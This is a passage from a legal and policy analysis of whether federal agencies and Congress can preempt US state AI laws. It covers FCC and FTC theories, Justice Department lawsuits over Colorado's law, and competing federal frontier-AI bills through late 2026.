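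That left the Communications Act of 1934, which lets the FCC regulate telecommunications services such as telephone lines, but not AI models, which are not telecommunications services. In November Bullock had also written that precedent clearly excluded AI from the Act's other main category, "information services." He omitted that point in December, perhaps wisely, because the Act defines an information service partly as one that generates information over telecommunications, which an online chatbot arguably does. Classifying AI as an information service would not help the FCC much, though, because it has little power over such services. In *Mozilla v. FCC* (2019), a federal appeals court held that the commission could not impose a blanket ban on state broadband rules after disclaiming the authority to make such rules itself.

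In September 2025, before the executive order, the FCC asked whether state AI laws were getting in the way of building wired networks. PYMNTS reported that industry groups' filings urged the commission to use a different basis, section 253 of the Communications Act, which overrides state rules that prohibit a company from providing telecommunications service or have that effect. This might work against a state that stopped a telephone company from using AI to manage its network, but it is hard to see how publishing a safety framework could stop anyone from providing telephone service. Section 253 also only removes state rules and does not give the FCC power to impose a disclosure standard on AI developers.

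In reply comments published by the California Attorney General, state attorneys general argued that the FCC lacked authority to preempt state AI laws and that its question was too vague for states to know which of their laws were at risk. The Electronic Privacy Information Center and two other groups also argued, in EPIC (2026), that Congress had not given the FCC this jurisdiction.

Some supporters of preemption agreed with them. Lawrence Spiwak, whom Bullock described as a staunch supporter, reviewed the Communications Act and its case law and called the attempt "a Quixotic exercise in futility." His conclusion carries more weight than the same conclusion from a state attorney general because it goes against the policy he favors. Courts require clear permission from Congress on major questions, which weakens the FCC's case as it does the case for the BEAD condition. Since 2024, they have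 also stopped deferring to an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous statute.

In December 2025 the FCC's chairman, Brendan Carr, said the commission would start the proceeding and was "open-minded on where that goes," according to FedScoop. A year later the FCC did not appear to have started it. Under the order, the proceeding was to follow the Commerce Department's list of onerous laws, which was also late.

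### Does Colorado's law make AI companies deceive people?

Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits deceptive business practices, meaning those likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters. According to the order, Colorado's 2024 law would push companies to make their models give false answers to avoid unequal results for different groups. If those answers would deceive consumers, a company could not obey both laws, and the federal one would prevail.

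Bullock found this very hard to argue, largely because of the word "unlawful" in Colorado's definition of algorithmic discrimination as "unlawful differential treatment or impact." Suppose a bank's model rejects more applicants from one racial group than another. Colorado's act did not require the bank to remove that difference if other laws allowed it, and if another law already prohibited it, the duty to change the model came from that law. An altered output also need not deceive anyone if the company explains what the model does, and Colorado's act required extensive disclosure. As far as Bullock could tell, the FTC had never used its ban on deception to preempt a state civil rights or consumer protection law. Under President Biden, the agency had suggested that selling racially biased algorithms might itself violate the FTC Act.

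The order gave the FTC 90 days to explain its theory (Moriarty, 2026, *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*). The commission published a proposed policy statement on July 1, 2026, almost four months after the deadline. By then Colorado had replaced the law. The FTC approved the proposal 2–0 and took comments until July 31.

Arnold & Porter's *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Preemption of State AI Laws* (2026) explains the FTC's reasoning: AI companies lead people to expect outputs that serve the user's own aims as accurately as the technology allows. A company that secretly steers a model toward an ideological aim breaks that expectation, and complying with state law does not excuse it. The theory does not cover honest mistakes. It also does not cover measures to block illegal content or prevent cyberattacks, according to Spencer Fane's *FTC Proposes New Policy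 on AI Accuracy*, so it provides little basis for challenging frontier AI laws.

Under the proposal, a company can avoid deception by disclosing what its model aims to do, provided the disclosure is prominent enough to change what users expect. This concession supports Bullock's point, because a company that can alter a model to comply with Colorado law and tell users about the change can obey both laws. Arnold & Porter thought the FTC might instead argue that such laws obstruct the purpose of the FTC Act by pressing developers to make changes that are difficult to disclose fully. That argument would still be novel, and judges would decide for themselves what the FTC Act preempts, since a policy statement does not bind them.

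Colorado's new law makes the theory harder to defend. The state dropped the special duty and instead provided that its ordinary anti-discrimination law applies when automated tools influence important decisions. According to Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That’s Not Enough* (2026), the FTC said the new version "poses many of the same concerns" because liability for discrimination would still pressure developers to alter outputs. But older civil rights laws create the same pressure whenever an employer uses software to choose among job applicants. Courts would probably hesitate to find that Congress put those laws in doubt when it banned deceptive business practices.

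The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, urged the FTC to withdraw the proposal. EFF (2026) argued that the proposal would violate the First Amendment by making the FTC a judge of which AI outputs are accurate enough, and that the FTC could not preempt state laws Congress had left alone. The Massachusetts Attorney General (2026) and 20 other attorneys general, including Colorado's, filed a joint comment. The FTC does not appear to have issued a final statement by December 2026.

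Colorado's attorney general, Philip Weiser, threatened to sue over the executive order and led a multistate letter to the FCC, according to Broadband Breakfast's *State Attorneys General to FCC*. Bullock had expected relatively little resistance from Colorado because its governor disliked the 2024 law. He had also wondered who would have standing to sue if the attorney general declined.

### What the signed order suggested about targets

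The leaked draft had blamed SB 53 and Colorado's law on "a fear-based regulatory capture strategy," meaning that companies had stirred up fear to get rules that suited them. The signed order dropped this accusation, along with the draft's other remarks on SB 53 and catastrophic risk. Bullock considered the removal a minor win for people worried about AI safety, partly because the White House's AI Action Plan had taken such risks seriously in July. But the order's operative sections still allowed the Justice Department to sue over SB 53.

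The new child safety exemption did not cover lawsuits or grants, but some conservative commentators said agencies would leave child safety laws alone anyway. Bullock was less sure agencies could, because states might turn many of the laws the White House disliked into child safety laws.

### The Justice Department's cases

Bullock had expected the task force to have few good grounds for lawsuits. He reasoned that if existing federal regulations preempted an expensive state AI law, companies could sue without the government's help, and he knew of no such suit against the most prominent laws.

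Elon Musk's company xAI sued to challenge Colorado's 2024 law on April 9, 2026, and on April 24 the Justice Department (2026) moved to intervene on different grounds. Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* described this as apparently the government's first attempt to invalidate a state AI law since the order. Relying on the Equal Protection Clause of the Fourteenth Amendment, the department objected that Colorado required companies to prevent unintentional differences between racial groups and between the sexes, while exempting some discrimination meant to increase diversity or redress past discrimination.

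Section 3 of the order allowed suits on any legal ground, so the task force did not have to rely on the commerce clause. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* noted that the department's complaint did not mention effects on other states and that its press release did not mention the task force. The complaint's omission fits Bullock's low opinion of the commerce clause argument, but he had not discussed equal protection.

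The equal protection claim was serious but hard to extend to other kinds of AI law. The exemption for diversity was probably the part of the law most vulnerable to challenge, because the Supreme Court has become much less tolerant of racial preferences. The objection to liability for unintentional differences was weaker, since federal employment law has imposed similar liability since 1971. Neither argument would work against a law that requires companies to publish safety frameworks or report incidents.

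No court ruled on whether Colorado's law was constitutional. According to Arnold & Porter, the court stayed enforcement because the state was likely to replace the law. Colorado repealed it in May, which removed the administration's main target but left the administration without a precedent to use against other states.

In August the department supported xAI again, in a challenge to Minnesota's ban on AI "nudification" tools, which make fake nude images of real people. Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026) reported that the department filed a statement of interest, which gives a court the government's views without making the government a party. Minnesota's law is not only a child safety law, but it deals with a closely related harm. The filing makes it harder to assume, as the conservative commentators had, that the department would choose not to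 oppose such laws.

The Commerce Department was supposed to identify further targets by March 11, 2026, but it still had not published its list when Jenner & Block wrote about the Colorado intervention. In November the Justice Department created another AI task force, but *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* (Dille, 2026) described its job as coordinating criminal and civil enforcement involving AI. The Justice Department did not challenge SB 53 or the RAISE Act in its Colorado and Minnesota filings.

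## Which state laws Congress should override, and for how long

Unlike the Justice Department and federal agencies, Congress can override a whole class of state AI laws with a single statute. It must still write the statute in a form the Constitution allows and decide which state laws to override.

### Can Congress tell states to stop?

In 1992 Congress barred states from authorizing sports betting. New Jersey later wanted to legalize it, and in *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018) the Supreme Court struck down the federal law. The Court held that Congress may not order state legislatures to pass laws or to refrain from passing them. Congress could have banned sports betting directly, and that ban would have overridden any state law. To preempt state law, a federal provision must rest on one of Congress's own powers, such as its power over interstate commerce, and must regulate private parties by giving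 them duties or rights.

The House moratorium looked like an order to states because it barred them from enforcing laws regulating AI, but that alone would not have made it invalid. The Airline Deregulation Act is also worded as an order to states, and the Court explained in *Murphy* that the Act in substance gives airlines a right to operate free of certain state rules. AI companies could have described the moratorium similarly, as a right to build and sell AI free of state laws aimed at it. The sports betting law at issue in *Murphy* gave no such right to anyone who wanted to take bets.

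Fu and Phillips-Robins (2025) took a stricter view in *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?*, a history for the Carnegie Endowment. They wrote that Congress may not bar states from a field unless it also creates a federal scheme regulating the private parties involved. The House moratorium included no such scheme, so it would have failed their test. But *Murphy* does not clearly require one, and giving private parties a right to be free of state regulation may be enough. The final BEAD versions mostly avoided the issue because a state would have accepted the ban in return for money. A bill that puts federal duties on AI developers and overrides state laws on the same subject would be even safer legally.

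### What is a "generally applicable" law?

Preemption bills usually exempt laws that do not single out AI. Bullock found that experts agree on little else about what this exemption means. SB 53 is an easy case. It puts new requirements specifically on AI companies, so a court would probably not exempt it.

Tennessee's ELVIS Act is a harder case. It prohibits using any technology to copy an artist's voice without permission, but the state plainly passed it in 2024 because AI had made such copying much better. A third kind of law doesn't mention AI and wasn't passed because of it, but still burdens AI more than it burdens anything else. For example, a state may have long required companies to delete a customer's personal information on request. A shop can comply by deleting a line from a database, but a developer whose model learned from the information might have to retrain the model.

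If judges look only at a law's wording, both the ELVIS Act and the deletion law are exempt. If they look at why the legislature acted, the ELVIS Act probably loses its exemption and the deletion law keeps it. If they compare burdens, both might lose it. The June 29 version of the moratorium included a burden test, so LawAI doubted that version protected the laws Marsha Blackburn cared about.

LawAI found no case that settles the matter, and Bullock expected courts to reach different conclusions over a period of years. This is a serious defect in a temporary ban, because a three-year ban might expire before anyone knew which laws it had covered. In the meantime, cautious states would probably not enforce laws it might cover.

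### Electricity, airlines and four rules

In "AI Federalism," Bullock used mostly historical evidence to argue that nobody can correctly divide authority over a young technology in advance. He concluded that Congress should preempt fairly narrow groups of state laws, one at a time, in response to what states have done.

When electricity reached American homes in the 1880s, it had to come from a generator within a few miles, and cities regulated it. Alternating current later carried power much farther, and states began to take over regulation in 1907. In 1935, after courts had struck down state rules on interstate sales, Congress passed the Federal Power Act, which gave a federal commission authority over interstate transmission and wholesale sales and left retail sales to the states. A legislator in the 1880s could not have drawn that line, because the interstate power market did not exist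 yet. Bullock wrote that if Congress had instead applied something like the moratorium to electricity, federal officials would have ended up licensing electricians and deciding which towns should bury their power lines.

The airline statute shows that preemption can be sensible even when Congress wants less regulation at every level. But by 1978 Congress had decades of experience with air travel, and it preempted only state regulation of rates, routes and services. Airport noise, which affects both interstate travel and people living near runways, took longer to resolve. Courts, local governments, Congress and federal agencies all took part, responding to jet engines and much larger airports.

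Bullock drew four rules for AI from this history. First, the scope of preemption should match the scope of the federal policy that comes with it. If Congress requires frontier developers to publish safety information and protects their whistleblowers, it can override the parts of SB 53 on those subjects, but it should leave state laws on self-driving cars alone. Second, preemption should target fairly narrow categories of law that legislators already understand. Third, if Congress wants no regulation in some area, it should choose that deliberately. The moratorium's supporters had mostly promised to write federal rules later, and Bullock thought the ban would have reduced the political pressure on Congress to keep that promise. Fourth, preemption should leave room for revision, which in practice means it should expire soon.

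Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, had proposed something close to this. His proposal would have imposed transparency requirements on frontier developers that were slightly stricter than the states' own. In exchange, Congress would have preempted four categories of state law for three years: algorithmic pricing, algorithmic discrimination, disclosure mandates and "mental health." Bullock thought the last category was too broad, since Ball seemed to have in mind only AI systems that provide therapy. He also thought three years might be too long, given that ChatGPT had not yet been released three years before he wrote, and suggested two.

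But Ball's trade does not fit the rule about matching scope, because a federal transparency regime for frontier models does not replace a state law on algorithmic pricing. Bullock declined to judge whether the trade was good policy, but said it struck roughly the right balance. He seems willing to accept a mismatch in scope when the definitions are precise and the ban is short.

### What waiting costs, and what haste costs

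Bullock called gradual preemption the only sensible approach because nobody can foresee how a new technology will develop or what rules it will need. That reasoning applies at least as well to AI, which is changing faster than electricity did. The pace of the older examples is harder to apply to AI, because about half a century passed between the first electric homes and the Federal Power Act, and AI companies can't wait that long for a settled rule.

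Congress has also sometimes preempted state law early in a technology's development. In 1996, when most Americans were not yet online, it passed Section 230, which protects websites from most liability, including under state law, for what their users post. Two years later, the Internet Tax Freedom Act barred states from imposing new taxes on internet access for three years. Bullock cited the tax law as an example of good deregulatory preemption. It was suitably narrow, but it came early in the life of the commercial internet. It also shows that an expiry date doesn't guarantee that preemption will end, because Congress kept renewing the ban and made it permanent in 2016.

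Fu and Phillips-Robins make a better case for waiting, because their examples show that Congress can act quickly once a state goes too far. Vermont passed a law in 2014 requiring labels on genetically modified food. Less than a month after the law took effect, President Obama signed a bill that overrode it and set a much weaker federal standard. Car manufacturers opposed federal emissions rules while California was the only state with limits, then asked for national standards once New York and Pennsylvania began considering their own. In 1967 Congress overrode the states' rules but let California apply for a waiver. Fu and Phillips-Robins conclude that the best time to preempt is after conflicting laws begin to multiply and before states become attached to them.

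They did not think AI had reached that point in September 2025. Forty-one states had passed 107 laws on AI in 2024, but most were narrow. Twenty-two states had banned AI-generated child sexual abuse material or other nonconsensual sexual images, and sixteen had set up bodies to study AI. Colorado's 2024 act was unusual and open to criticism, but other states were not copying it.

Defenders of the moratorium, such as Adam Thierer, worried about what state laws cost companies in the meantime. Bullock accepted part of this argument. He thought early rules can become hard to remove even when they turn out badly, and he counted this as a reason to preempt sooner.

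So far waiting has cost developers relatively little. Colorado replaced its act before the original took effect, although companies that had prepared for it will not recover what they spent. The frontier laws in California and New York require little that is new. But costs may rise. Illinois has added audits, and in November 2026 California unveiled proposals for emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside AI labs, according to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

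Preemption could also leave developers worse off. As Fu and Phillips-Robins pointed out, a single federal regulator can become a bottleneck, and critics have long accused the Food and Drug Administration and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission of slowing innovation. Fu and Phillips-Robins still thought the case for federal regulation was strongest for the development of general-purpose models, which companies build once, at great expense, for the whole country.

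### The Great American AI Act

On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. The draft joined a growing number of proposed federal frameworks, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). It would have required large frontier developers to publish and follow safety plans, report incidents and pay for independent audits. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small office in the Commerce Department, would have run the system. According to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), the draft would have authorized $100 million a year for CAISI, up from its current $15 million.

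In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called this the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed. He was most impressed by the power to write detailed regulations. The Illinois law sets vague requirements for auditors and has developers choose and pay their own, so he expected auditors to compete for business by being undemanding. Under the federal framework, CAISI could license auditors, revoke their licenses and set rules on conflicts of interest. Commerce could also set minimum standards for safety plans, whereas a plan that Bullock considered cursory had been enough for xAI to comply with SB 53.

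Bullock became more impatient for a federal law after June 12, when the Trump administration used export controls to stop foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 model, which in practice forced the company to withdraw it from the public. He thought the government would keep improvising until it had a proper statute for such decisions. A year earlier the same administration had been dismissing this kind of risk, so a ten-year moratorium passed in 2025 would have stayed in force long after the official view of AI had changed.

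Even so, he judged that the draft would do more harm than good as written because of its preemption clause, which would have barred states for three years from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model."

The clause was too broad by the standards of "AI Federalism." The new federal duties applied to frontier developers and concerned catastrophic risk, while the clause covered models of every size and state laws on any subject. For example, the draft would have overridden California's AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, and left small developers with no equivalent duty. Trahan's office said it intended this as relief for startups and open-source developers. That would satisfy Bullock's demand that the choice be deliberate, at least if Congress as a whole had made it.

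Bullock was more worried about laws that states had not yet passed. He expected them to pass stronger ones between 2027 and 2029, as the risks became harder to deny, and feared that the draft would lock in a 2026 framework indefinitely. The three-year limit should have eased that fear somewhat, but he had reason not to rely on it, because Congress rarely passes AI laws and repeatedly renewed the internet tax ban.

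### The dispute over the word "model"

No existing preemption statute uses the phrase "specifically regulating." Bullock expected courts to consider what a state law does in practice, not just what it claims to regulate. California, for example, banned the sale of meat from pigs that could not walk. The Supreme Court struck down the ban in *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012) because it worked as an order to slaughterhouses, whose operations federal law already controlled. Bullock argued that the draft would similarly probably override a state law on chatbots if companies could realistically comply only by changing how they trained their models.

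*A Missing Word Makes a Big Difference*, a reply in the newsletter Out of Control, objected that Bullock repeatedly wrote "AI development" where the draft said "artificial intelligence model" development. The draft defined a model as a set of numerical weights that a computer learns from data. A system is a product built on a model, such as a chatbot or a tool for screening job applicants. The draft limited "development" to acts "with respect to an artificial intelligence model prior to its deployment," including training and fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose). It also expressly preserved state laws that apply after deployment. Most state AI laws regulate products and their use, so on this reading the draft was very narrow.

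| State law | Bullock | *A Missing Word* |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, RAISE Act, SB 315 | Overridden | Overridden |
| California's AB 2013, on training data | Almost certainly overridden | Probably overridden in part |
| Texas's TRAIGA, on harmful uses of AI | Almost certainly overridden | Survives |
| Colorado's SB 26-189, on automated decisions | Almost certainly overridden | Survives for most developers |
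| Idaho's chatbot safety law | Possibly overridden | Survives |

The Texas law, TRAIGA, shows how much depends on the word. Among other things, it prohibits developing an AI system that impersonates a child while describing sexual conduct. Bullock read this as a rule about development, which the draft would override. The reply pointed out that the prohibition concerns systems, and that Texas cannot seek a civil penalty over a system nobody has deployed.

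Two companies could break this rule in different ways. The first writes instructions telling an existing model to play a child. It has not changed the model's weights, so it has not developed a model, and the draft would not protect it. The second fine-tunes a model to play a child and then offers it to the public. Under the draft, fine-tuning is development, but offering the result is deployment. Texas could say it was punishing the company for offering the system, and the company could reply that its alleged offense was developing it. Texas would have the better argument, but a court would have to decide.

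So Bullock was wrong to treat TRAIGA as almost certainly preempted, and the reply's correction also matters for Colorado and Idaho. An Idaho chatbot company can meet most of its duties with filters, disclosures and account settings, without retraining anything. But the reply overstated how clearly the draft's definitions settle the matter. California's SB 942 requires large AI companies to watermark the images, audio and video their services generate. That sounds like a rule about deployed products, but Trahan's office listed it among the laws the draft would partly preempt. Judges might read the clause as broadly as this sponsor's staff did.

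### From one national standard to a federal minimum

After the executive order called for a preemption bill, the White House published its own plan on March 20, 2026. According to Manatt's *Major Federal AI Developments Signal a Rapidly Shifting Regulatory Landscape*, the plan asked Congress to act on seven priorities, including protecting children, preventing censorship and preempting "cumbersome" state AI laws. "Cumbersome" describes how much trouble a law causes but not its subject, so it is an even vaguer guide to drafting than "generally applicable."

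On July 23, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, with two more sponsors from each party. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, it would have barred states from imposing new duties on developers in the three areas the bill itself regulates: transparency about catastrophic risk, independent auditing and verification, and incident reporting. It left alone state laws protecting minors and state rules for companies that deploy or use AI.

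This was close to the one-for-one trade Bullock had asked for. In the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *What They're Saying*, he called the bill "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced," though he wanted some changes. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which also welcomed the bill, wanted state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements were ready. That was reasonable, since Commerce would have had 180 days to write the main rules. The summary gives no expiry date for the preemption, whereas the June draft set one at three years.

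In November Trahan released a revised version that abandoned a single national standard and instead set minimum rules that states could exceed. Obernolte has not formally joined it. Two more frontier AI proposals appeared in early December, and *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared all three. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a House discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let CAISI limit how fast a model's capabilities grow. None of the three would override stronger state laws.

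A federal floor avoids the harms Bullock feared from broad preemption, but it gives developers much less of the uniformity they wanted. A company that met the federal minimum would still have to follow a stricter California law, unless it could not obey both or the state law obstructed the federal one. Representative Scott Peters, a Democratic sponsor of the July bill, praised it for setting uniform standards "instead of a fifty-state patchwork" (Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026).

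Any bill that does not pass before the new Congress begins in January 2027 will have to start again. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won at least 259 House seats and a 56–44 Senate majority in the November elections. In late 2025 supporters of preemption needed about seven Democratic senators to overcome a filibuster, but with 44 Republicans in the new Senate they will need 16. Democrats who want a federal floor will need at least four Republican senators, plus either President Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto.
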